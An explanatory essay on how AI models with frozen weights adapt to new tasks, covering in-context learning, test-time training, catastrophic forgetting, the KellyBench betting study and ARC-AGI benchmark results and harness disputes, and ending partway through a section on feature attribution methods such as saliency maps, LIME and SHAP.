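A model with a fixed objective and frozen weights can still use information that arrives later. For example, the hospital that wants its X-rays sorted by an unstated criterion supplies twelve sorted films. Its software could put the films into a model's input, have the model try many possible criteria, or save the staff's later corrections in a file. Developers could also train the model a little further on the films. These options differ in what they change, how long the change lasts and the resources they require.

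| Route | What changes | How long it lasts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | The text or images in the input | As long as they stay in the input | Space in the input, computation for each request |
| Longer reasoning and search | The candidate answers the model tries | Until the task ends | Computation for each task |
| Notes and retrieval | Files outside the model | Until a person or program deletes them | Finding and processing the right passage |
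| Test-time training | A temporary addition to the weights | Usually one task | A short training run for each task |
| Continual learning | The weights themselves | Until later training overwrites it | Repeated training, with a risk to older abilities |

### Examples in the input

In-context learning needs no training at all. For a new question $q$, the model gives each possible answer $a$ the probability

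$$p_\theta(a \mid E, q)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $E$ for the worked examples in the input. Adding or replacing examples changes the probabilities, while $\theta$ stays the same.

Examples in the input help much more on some tasks than on others. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) found that ten examples raised accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks, from 40.9% to 50.5%. They also used ARC, Chollet's collection of grid puzzles. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Even after fine-tuning on artificial puzzles of this kind, a model with 1 billion parameters solved only 5% of 80 puzzles using the example pairs in its input.

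### Longer reasoning and search

A model can get more out of the same demonstrations by proposing many rules, checking each one against them, and using the errors to produce better rules. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), a report on a yearly competition, calls this a refinement loop. A loop that the developer Poetiq built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro raised the model's score on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles, from 31% to 54%. The cost rose from $0.81 to $31 per puzzle, which works out to roughly $130 for each additional puzzle solved.

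More reasoning isn't always necessary. On one puzzle from the original set, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, which reasons for longer, used 138,000.

Search can also turn up rules that fit the examples only by luck. A rule that sorted X-rays at random would have a 1 in 4,096 chance of matching all twelve of the hospital's films. If the model tried 10,000 such rules, two or three would probably match all twelve and then fail on new films. The model therefore needs sensible candidates, which depend on what it learned in training. Chollet and colleagues conclude that reasoning systems work reliably where training covered the subject well and the task supplies feedback that software can check.

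### Notes and retrieval

Software can carry information from one task to the next by saving the staff's corrections to a file and adding the relevant ones to the input when a similar film arrives. Retrieval does the same with documents that other people wrote. Staff can read, correct and delete parts of such a memory, which they can't easily do with a model's weights.

In *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that no practical change to a model's weights would let it do some tasks. If a medical guideline is published after training, adjusting the network to unlabelled X-rays will never reveal what the guideline recommends, but a document search will. A network that cannot multiply twenty-digit numbers exactly can use a calculator.

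The guideline example is an unequal comparison because only the search has access to the guideline. Developers who had the document could also train the model on it. Wang and colleagues call their formal result, that outside resources extend what a system can handle, "tautological by design", and they do not claim that retrieval beats fine-tuning in practice. Retrieval's practical advantage is that it makes a new document available at once without changing the model's other abilities. But the document reaches the model only as input, so a larger memory won't help if the search returns the wrong passage or the model is poor at using the right one.

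### Training on a task's own examples

Test-time training does change a model's weights, but only for the task at hand. Suppose an ARC puzzle has four demonstration pairs. Akyürek and colleagues set one pair aside and train the model to predict that pair's output from the other three, then repeat with each of the other pairs. They make more practice tasks, up to 250 per puzzle, by rotating or flipping the grids and swapping colours. The training adjusts a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, while the original weights stay frozen. The model then answers several transformed versions of the real question, and the method selects the most frequent answers. The next puzzle starts with a fresh adapter.

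On the 80 puzzles, this raised the small model's accuracy about sixfold, from 5% to 29%. (Counts elsewhere in the paper suggest that 5 and 29 may be numbers of puzzles, in which case accuracy rose from 6% to 36%.) A model with 8 billion parameters reached 53.0% on the full public validation set of 400 puzzles. Combined with a system that searches for programs, it reached 61.9%, about the average human score.

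This adaptation depended partly on the researchers' knowledge that rotating every grid in an ARC puzzle preserves its logic. Without such transformations, the small model solved 55% fewer puzzles. A hospital would have to work out which changes don't affect whether an X-ray meets its own criterion. Mirroring the X-ray would be harmless if the criterion were image quality, but not if it were whether the heart lies on the usual side.

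Test-time training can be cheap. According to Chollet and colleagues, the winners of both the 2024 and 2025 competitions used it, and the 2025 winner solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.20 each. By comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize (2025), the organisation that runs the competition. It was the best commercial model ARC Prize had verified by then without an added refinement loop. CompressARC, a network with 76,000 weights, relies on test-time training alone. It starts from random weights for every puzzle, trains only on that puzzle for about 20 minutes on one consumer graphics card, and solves 20% of the original evaluation set.

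### Why models do not simply keep learning

Discarding the adapter also protects the model's older abilities. If developers kept training the same weights on new material, the model could lose what it had learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. A model with two weights is enough to show how this happens. Suppose it predicts how many days a patient will stay in hospital as

$$\text{prediction} = w_1 + w_2\, s$$

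where $s$ is 1 at the first hospital and 0 at the second. Patients stay 4 days at the first hospital and 6 at the second. Training starts with both weights at zero and uses only patients from the first hospital. Both weights contribute equally to the prediction there, so training raises each of them to 2, and the model correctly predicts 4 days.

Training then moves on to the second hospital. Because $s$ is 0, only $w_1$ affects the prediction, and training raises it to 6 while $w_2$ stays at 2. The model is now right about the second hospital but predicts 8 days for the first. Weights of 6 and −2 would be right for both. Training on a mixture of patients would find them, but training on the second hospital alone does not, because the loss no longer includes errors at the first. In a large network, many abilities depend on the same weights, so new training can disturb seemingly unrelated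 old abilities.

Developers can prevent much of this by mixing old examples with the new ones. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) reports that the most common way to add a substantial amount of new data is to discard the network and train another from scratch on the old and new data together, which can cost millions of dollars for a large language model.

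Their own experiments concern a different problem, loss of plasticity, in which a network that has trained for a long time can become worse at learning anything new, whether or not it needs to remember old tasks. To measure this, Dohare and colleagues made tasks from pairs of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, such as telling cats from houses. About half a million pairs are possible. A network trained on one pair, was tested on new images from the same two classes, and then moved on to the next pair with its existing weights. The tasks were equally hard on average, so a falling score meant that the network was learning less well. On early tasks, the networks got up to 88% of test images right. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a network without non-linear steps, and some did worse.

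In a second experiment, an 18-layer network started with five classes of the CIFAR-100 image collection and added five at a time until it reached 100, while continuing to train on the old ones. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same classes, so its earlier training helped. After 40 classes it fell behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower.

The third experiment used reinforcement learning to teach a simulated four-legged robot to walk. When the researchers changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps, a standard learning method did well until the first change and then kept getting worse. Even when the friction stayed constant, performance collapsed after improving for about 3 million steps, and after 20 million steps the robot failed in every episode.

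In the networks, more and more units had become inactive. A typical unit outputs zero when its total input is negative. If that happens for every example, small changes to its incoming weights have no effect on the loss, so training doesn't change them and the unit stays inactive. Dohare and colleagues addressed this with continual backpropagation, which at each step resets a tiny share of the least-used units to random starting weights. This method maintained the ability to learn in all three settings. A simple penalty on large weights also maintained it in the ImageNet experiment, over at least 5,000 tasks, but worked less well with the robot. Plasticity loss is therefore not inevitable in neural networks. It is unclear whether these remedies would work for large language models, because the researchers could not afford such long experiments on them.

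### Whether frozen weights are the main obstacle

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and one of the researchers behind the plasticity experiments, is among those who think systems are seriously limited because they stop learning when training ends. Dohare and colleagues point out that markets, preferences and equipment keep changing, while a deployed network learns nothing from its own successes and mistakes. They argue that these systems would be much more powerful if they could keep learning, as animals do. Their results also show why developers freeze the weights, since a network that keeps learning by standard methods might eventually lose its ability to learn.

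The opposing view is that the whole system can learn even if the network does not. An input long enough to hold a month of corrections, together with a searchable archive, might do everything that changing the weights would do. This argument is persuasive for facts and explicit instructions. If a hospital changes its definition of an urgent case, adding one sentence to the input is enough. The argument is less clear for skills that people find hard to put into words. A radiologist who has read 10,000 films has learned to notice things that she could not write down in a page of notes, and processing all 10,000 films with every request would take a lot of computation.

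A comparison of in-context learning and weight changes should give both methods the same information. Akyürek and colleagues came close to this on BIG-Bench Hard, where they added no task-specific transformations. The model scored 50.5% with ten examples in its input and 57.8% when it also trained on those examples. On a few tasks with strict structural rules, such as matching brackets, the gain was 20 to 50 percentage points. So, at least in the language models of 2024, a model could learn things from examples by changing its weights that it missed when it only had them in its input. The experiment covers only a handful of examples and one task at a time, so it doesn't show how an archive of notes would compare with continual learning over months.

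### Betting through a football season

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026), from the start-up General Reasoning, is a longer test of adaptation with frozen weights. It had language models bet through a simulation of the 2023–24 English Premier League season. The models could write code, keep files and train their own forecasting models, so the system as a whole could still learn. The models started with match results going back to 1993 and player statistics from 2008. On each of 120 matchdays, they received bookmakers' actual odds, placed at least one bet, and then received the results and new player data. They had no internet access and had to follow a rule-based strategy, because their training data probably included the season's results.

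All five models in the main comparison lost money on average over five runs:

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% |

An earlier version covered eight models with three runs each. Grady and colleagues left Grok 4.20, Arcee Trinity and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite out of the main results because they could not reliably finish the season. Two of Trinity's runs placed no bets at all. The averages are also unstable. Kyunghyang Shinmun's news report on the earlier version, *첨단 AI 모델들이 프리미어리그 경기에 베팅했더니···“모두 손실”*, gives averages of −13.6% for GPT-5.4 and −43.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With five runs, GPT-5.4 overtook Claude Opus 4.6, and Gemini's average fell by more than 20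 points. These models all date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones have since replaced the leading three.

The AI models' betting losses alone do not show that reasoning under changing conditions remains unsolved, though Jacobs took them as a sign of this in *Study finds even the best AI models lose money betting on soccer*. The market is hard to beat. The odds included a bookmaker's margin of about 5.3%, so in an even contest a bettor must be right about 53% of the time to break even. A person with two years' experience with football models made 5.1%, but on only 39 bets, and that person's own model gave a 38% chance of a loss. An AI researcher new to betting lost 4.3%. A standard forecasting method from 1997 lost 15.4%, a smaller loss than those of three of the five AI models.

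A season also gives slow feedback. The benchmark takes its name from the Kelly criterion, a rule for choosing stakes. If a winning £1 bet earns a profit of $r$ and the bettor thinks it will win with probability $p$, the rule stakes this fraction of the available money:

$$f = \frac{rp - (1-p)}{r}$$

At even odds ($r = 1$), a bettor who believes the chance of winning is 60% stakes 20% of their money on each bet. If the true chance is 50%, then 50 wins and 50 losses leave $1.2^{50} \times 0.8^{50}$, or 13%, of the money. The bettor expected 60 wins, but 50 is only about two standard deviations below that, so most of the money is gone before there is reasonably strong evidence of a mistake. Staking a quarter as much each time would have left 88%.

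Even so, a model could safely limit its losses if its forecasts seemed unreliable, because the rules allowed penny bets. Making 120 of them would have lost at most about half a percent of the £220 starting bankroll, a better result than any of the five averages. One GPT-5.4 run switched to penny bets after concluding from its results that it had no advantage over the bookmakers. Most runs kept betting on forecasts that were less accurate than the odds.

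Grady and colleagues also compared runs by how much the models changed their approach. Fully adaptive runs lost 11.1% on average, partly adaptive ones 49.6% and static ones 70.0%. The adaptive runs they describe came from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which also chose their stakes more carefully, so adaptation may explain only part of the difference. The number of static runs is also unclear. According to the paper's text, most runs never updated their forecasting model, but its table of failures lists only 7 of 25.

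The logs give better evidence of adaptation than the returns. On the first matchday, one GLM-5 run correctly flagged its forecasts for Luton Town as meaningless, because the club had just been promoted and had no Premier League matches in the data. It stopped betting on Luton but went on betting on the two other promoted teams. Another GLM-5 run wrote three reviews of its losses, each of which correctly blamed its assumption of a fixed 25% chance of a draw and too much weight on home advantage, but it did not act on them. Other losses had little to do with adaptation. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for choosing stakes but never managed to run it, and accidentally bet 98% of its remaining money on one match.

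Claude Opus 4.6 made better use of outside knowledge once experts had picked out what mattered. When Grady and colleagues gave it a research report and over 30 papers on forecasting and betting, it did not read all the papers thoroughly, and its average result over three runs was worse than before. They then gave it the checklist that betting experts had written for grading the strategies, and its average return rose to −0.7%, again over only three runs.

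## What tests on unfamiliar tasks have shown

A football season rewards luck and knowledge of betting as well as adaptation. Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to remove most of these other influences, and he began by defining what they should measure. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Suppose two systems both learn to sort a hospital's X-rays by its unstated criterion and reach 95% accuracy, one after twelve films and the other after 100,000. They are equally skilled, but by this definition the first is more intelligent, unless its developers had built the criterion in. Leaving out some weights, Chollet's formula is

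$$\text{intelligence} \sim \text{average over tasks of } \frac{\text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Priors are what the system knows at the start, and experience is the information it receives while learning. Generalization difficulty is how far the test situations go beyond both. Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because Chollet defines them by the length of the shortest computer programs. The ARC tests approximate them by requiring little prior knowledge, supplying little experience and scoring what the system can then do.

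### A grid puzzle and a game

Grids in the original puzzle collection, now called ARC-AGI-1, have up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. A puzzle's first example pair might start with a red block of nine cells, a blue block of four and a single green cell, and end with only the red block. The rule could be to keep the red block or to keep the largest one. If the second pair keeps the largest block, which is blue, and removes a small red one, that rules out colour. If the largest block was also the highest in both pairs, a third pair that keeps the largest block at the bottom rules out position. People need about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds for one from its successor, ARC-AGI-2.

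In March 2026, ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, which uses short games instead of puzzles. A player gets a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and a few unlabelled controls, but no instructions or stated goal. Language models receive the grid as text and are told which level they have reached. The games avoid words, numbers and cultural symbols, and rely only on basic ideas such as symmetry, gravity and objects that persist.

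In the game cd82, one key rotates a container and another dips it in paint. The target is a small pattern in the top left corner. A newcomer would press each key to see what it does, notice that the container's position decides which side gets painted, and guess that the result should match the pattern. If the guess is right, the level ends and a harder one begins. The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels require players to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

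### How hidden tasks enforce novelty

ARC Prize hides most of its test tasks to keep them out of training data. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the organisation's paper on the new test, 25 of the 135 games are public. Another 55 are semi-private, meaning ARC Prize uses them to test commercial models over the internet, with a small risk of leaks. The last 55 are for its competition, and very few partners have access to them. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and, by design, use different mechanics.

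ARC Prize also checked that the games differed from one another. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. To rule out success by luck, ARC Prize had software play at random. It aimed for games in which random play would solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, though it allowed easier first levels.

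Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of them completed every level. When ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that every game met this standard, not that a typical person solves all of them.

### Scoring by the number of actions

To measure efficiency, ARC Prize counts how many actions a player takes to complete each level and compares this with a human baseline. It ranks the people who completed the level by their number of actions and takes the middle one, or the third best of four. If the baseline is $h$ actions and the model takes $a$, the score for the level is

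$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

up to a cap slightly above 1. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many would score 1%, although ARC Prize stops a model after five times the human median. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5. Suppose the baseline is 20 actions per level and a model completes the first three levels in 20, 25 and 40 actions, then gets stuck. Its level scores are 1, 0.64 and 0.25, so its score for the game is

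$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 2 \times 0.64 + 3 \times 0.25}{15} \approx 20\%$$

A score of 20% therefore doesn't mean that a model solved a fifth of the games. For comparison, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

Squaring the ratio also makes progress look more sudden than it is. A model that improves from five times the baseline to twice the baseline gains 21 points on a level, then gains another 75 when it reaches the baseline.

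### From below 1% to 62.7%

All the models tested on ARC-AGI-3 at launch scored below 1%. ARC Prize first used the second-best of ten people as its baseline, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the top score, 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The April version of the paper uses the middle-ranked person as the baseline instead, and Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first. The table gives scores on the semi-private games under ARC Prize's usual test conditions.

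| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

After GPT-5.6 Sol's result in July, Alberto predicted in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that models would saturate the test by the end of the year if the trend continued. Claude Opus 5 quadrupled the record later that month, and Astra doubled the new record in September.

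In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize studied 160 recorded attempts to find out why the earlier models had failed. Coding agents compared the models' reasoning with a written strategy for each game, and a person checked the findings. In the most common failure, a model noticed what an action did but not how it helped reach the goal. In the game cd82, Claude Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth step that one key rotated the container, and by its sixth it had observed the paint, but it never combined the two to reproduce the pattern.

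Models also misidentified new games as familiar ones such as Tetris, Frogger or Breakout, and wasted actions on moves that suited those games. GPT-5.5 treated the game cd82 as one about sand and flooding. Models sometimes completed a level despite misunderstanding how the game worked. Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first level of the game ka59 in 37 actions under the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The error did not hinder it until the second level, which required matching shapes and pushing them.

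The test software was deleting much of the models' earlier work during these replays, which may be why they seemed unable to learn from what they had just done.

### What the harness changes

ARC Prize tested these models with its Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. After each action, the harness keeps the model's visible replies, which can include notes to itself. OpenAI found that the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to interpret the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

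OpenAI ran the model again with two settings from its own products. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning from one action to the next. Compaction summarises a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. The model's apparent inability to learn was therefore partly a lack of memory. OpenAI didn't repeat the experiment with GPT-5.5, so it is unclear how many of that model's errors had the same cause.

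The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. That comparison is unreliable because Opus 5 was tested on the harder, hidden games. In a reply reported in the article, Chollet said he would exclude a harness made for the benchmark but accept general settings that every customer can use, if testers report the settings and the cost. He conceded that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue".

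ARC Prize then added a second set of test conditions, the Provider Adapter harness, which lets a model use the memory features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores on the semi-private games for both harnesses and for each setting of how much the model reasons:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
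|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

The amount of reasoning hardly mattered with the Provider Adapter but mattered a great deal with the Standard harness, perhaps because that harness made the model work out again what it had already understood. The 61-point difference in the first row is harder to explain. If "none" really switches off private reasoning, the Provider Adapter has little to retain, so most of the difference must come from compaction or something else that differs between the harnesses. ARC Prize did not test the two features separately.

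Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. In a like-for-like comparison, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%. Her headline goes too far, however. GPT-5.6 Sol had very similar memory features in OpenAI's experiment and scored only 38.3%, on easier games. Those features kept Astra's earlier reasoning and a summary of its history, but supplied no information about the games, so Astra had to work out the rules itself. The results suggest that it could nearly always do so with both features, and much less often with only its notes.

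ARC Prize thinks a truly general system should manage with the Standard harness, which also allows comparison between companies. The score with memory features is more relevant to someone deciding whether to use Astra for a long task, since Astra has those features in practice. Newer models have since appeared, including Claude Fable 5.2, which leads a general index according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. On these games, there is much room to improve on Astra's score only with the Standard harness.

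A harness designed for the benchmark can contain its designers' ideas about how to play. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues report about 99% for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 with unchanged weights. Their harness makes the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against past moves and use it to plan.

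ARC Prize has not verified that result, which comes from the public games. Zeng and colleagues also used the stronger model to rerun any game with a score below 80, and kept the better score. ARC Prize has published a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, to show that a high score on them proves little.

### Fewer actions than people

At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people even when they solved a game. ARC Prize observed that recent models tend either to misunderstand a game or to play it about as efficiently as people do.

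Astra's notes suggest that it managed this by recording objects, positions and rules in a compact notation of its own. For example, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a planned series of changes to two coloured mechanisms. In a separate test with a harness that let it run code, Astra wrote a program to navigate a maze, then added others for combat and moving guards as it met them. One of its programs compared its predictions with what happened on the screen.

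The action count excludes anything a model does between moves, so a model can consider thousands of plans and still use only ten actions. People had no code or scratch pad. Astra learned from less interaction than people did, but its run at maximum effort cost about $315 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game before bonuses. Learning from less interaction matters most where each action is expensive or risky, as with a medical test, and least where trial and error costs almost nothing.

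### An earlier dispute over the format

Other aspects of a test's format besides the harness can affect its result. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles of gradually increasing difficulty. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Accuracy fell to zero once the puzzle had enough discs. Near that point, the models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had room for longer ones. Shojaee and colleagues took these results as evidence of a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

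The models had to list every move, and $n$ discs require at least $2^n - 1$ moves, or 1,023 for ten discs. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would complete that list without an error only 36% of the time, so if the whole list is marked right or wrong, a model that rarely errs will still fail most of the time. Fifteen discs require at least 32,767 moves, and a list that long may exceed a model's output limit.

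Lawsen made the point about output limits in a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. Models did well when he asked them for a program that would print the moves for fifteen discs, but this is weak evidence of reasoning because textbooks often use that program as an example. His more damaging objection was that the models had scored zero on some river-crossing puzzles in the original study that had no solution. Under the rules, a boat for three cannot take six or more pairs across.

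A later study, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked for the Tower of Hanoi moves in smaller portions. The models still failed at around eight discs, which need only 255 moves, so output limits explain only some of the failures on that puzzle. The models solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when the puzzles were solvable, which suggests that the test format caused the most dramatic river-crossing failures. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

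### Whether practice explains the gain

Developers can't train a model on the answers to hidden test games, but they can still train it on thousands of similar games. ARC Prize believes something like this happened with its first two tests. A developer can have a model generate and solve new grid puzzles, check the solutions with software, and train the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of such puzzles, few of the hidden ones would differ much from those the model had practised. In Chollet's terms, the model has more experience and the test has lower generalization difficulty, so the same score is evidence of less intelligence.

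ARC Prize found a sign of such practice in Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained grids of numbers and did not mention ARC or colours, yet the model's reasoning correctly matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta, as in the ARC puzzles. In an earlier case, OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset in the training of o3-preview, one of its early reasoning models.

Specialised training can produce high scores on these puzzles. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million weights that learned only from ARC data, including altered copies of the puzzles. By the company's own figure, it solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles after roughly four hours of training and testing on one graphics processor. The same kind of model solved only about 17% of ARC-AGI-2, so its skill did not carry over well even to harder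 puzzles in the same format.

Whether practice also explains the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores is disputed. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the test's format had become public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares the model's ARC-AGI-3 result with its result on Witness, a private collection of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, about the same as Claude Fable 5, although it had led Fable 5 by about ten points on ARC-AGI-3. Its gain over Claude Opus 4.8 was also much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3.

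In one of the Witness games, built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before it made a move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning considers this pattern consistent with training on data from the genre, but his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that a game with familiar mechanics may not test novelty at all, and that one poor result could be an isolated lapse. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite doing far worse overall. Ning later said that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, though by less. The two positions are compatible, because practice on similar games could have produced a real but limited improvement that is largest on the games most like those practiced.

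For Astra the question is more open, since ARC Prize's report does not discuss what OpenAI trained it on. Practice on similar games could have taught Astra to test each control, look for a target pattern and keep precise notes. It would still have had to learn each hidden game's rules by playing, which is adaptation in the ordinary sense. But it is unclear how well those habits would help it in a task that isn't a grid game.

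### From games to other unfamiliar tasks

ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalization but does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence. It notes that the games have a narrow format and are deterministic and closed-ended. In a deterministic game, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so a single trial can establish what a key does. A medical treatment, by contrast, may help one patient and not another. A hospital would need to treat about 200 people to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a treatment that helps 60% of patients from one that helps half of them. Outcomes in KellyBench's betting season were also uncertain, but the study tested models older than Astra, so it doesn't show how Astra would have done.

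A closed-ended game has a definite goal, and a player learns immediately when a level is complete. The player also knows that a solution exists, because ARC Prize excluded games that people could not solve. A scientist with an unexplained measurement has neither advantage. Software can check a win, and developers can generate any number of practice games, so Astra's success is compatible with ARC Prize's earlier view that reasoning models depend on training coverage and checkable answers. Refuting that view would require a good result in a field without such checks.

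In the September tests, Astra completed hidden games even with the Standard harness. Togelius and colleagues have argued that language models almost surely fail at games that were not in their training data, but Astra's results show that this cannot hold for every kind of unseen game. It may still hold for games that need fast reactions, which ARC Prize left out by making every game wait for the player's next move.

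There is less evidence from games that involve chance. OpenAI cites a demonstration in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after the model's training data ended. This is only one success, and the game is a sequel to a well-known one, so the model could have learned a good deal about the original from the web.

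## Faithful explanation and the limits of feature attribution

Astra's notes gave ARC Prize some evidence of how it played, but an image classifier returns only scores. A physician who wants to know why the classifier flagged her patient needs a separate explanation procedure. The most common kind is feature attribution, which gives each input feature, such as a pixel, a word or a patient's age, a share of the credit for the output. Much of the evidence about its reliability comes from tests between 2018 and 2022 on image classifiers and small networks for tabular data.

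### Convincing, predictive and faithful explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) points out that a plausible explanation may not be faithful. A developer could collect explanations written by radiologists and train a second network to write similar ones for the pneumonia classifier's outputs. The second network would learn what radiologists write about such images, but nothing in its training would connect its text to the classifier's computation. The text could convince a physician even if the classifier had used only the hospital's markings. For this reason, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue.

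*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes an explanation that has simulatability, because it helps people predict the model's outputs, but is not faithful. Suppose a model uses only age and criminal record to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Both are correlated with race in the data Rudin has studied, so a rule that predicts arrest for Black defendants could reproduce many of the model's outputs, although the model never receives anyone's race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica mistook this kind of rule for a faithful explanation of COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in US courts, when it fitted a linear model that included race to the scores and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race.

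### Saliency maps and LIME

A saliency map is a heatmap of each pixel's importance. In the simplest version, software calculates how fast the pneumonia score $f(x)$ changes with pixel $x_j$. This rate is the gradient, $\partial f/\partial x_j$. For the score $2x_1 + x_2$, the gradients are 2 and 1.

Small changes can miss large effects. Suppose a score equals $x$ until $x$ reaches 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although setting $x$ to 0 would lower the score from 1 to 0. A method called integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline $\bar{x}$, such as a black image, to the real input:

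$$\text{credit}_j = (x_j - \bar{x}_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(\bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x})\big)\,d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average gradient is 0.5 and the credit is 2 × 0.5 = 1. SmoothGrad, another variant, averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. Grad-CAM produces a coarser map from gradients at the network's last convolutional layer.

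LIME needs no access to the network's interior. It makes many altered copies $x'$ of the input, for example by hiding patches of the X-ray, and runs the model on each. It then fits a linear formula to the outputs by choosing the coefficients $\beta$ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\beta \cdot x' - f(x'))^2\big] + \lambda \lVert\beta\rVert^2$$

The last term keeps the coefficients small. A coefficient of 0.3 for a patch means that showing the patch raises the score by about 0.3 in the linear approximation. The result depends on how much the copies differ from the original, because a linear formula that fits small changes may not fit large ones.

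### SHAP and the copied feature

SHAP adapts a rule that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a payoff among the players of a game. The features are the players, and $v(S)$ is the expected output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. The method adds the features one at a time, records how much $v$ changes when feature $j$ joins, and averages over every possible order. With $p$ features, the credit is

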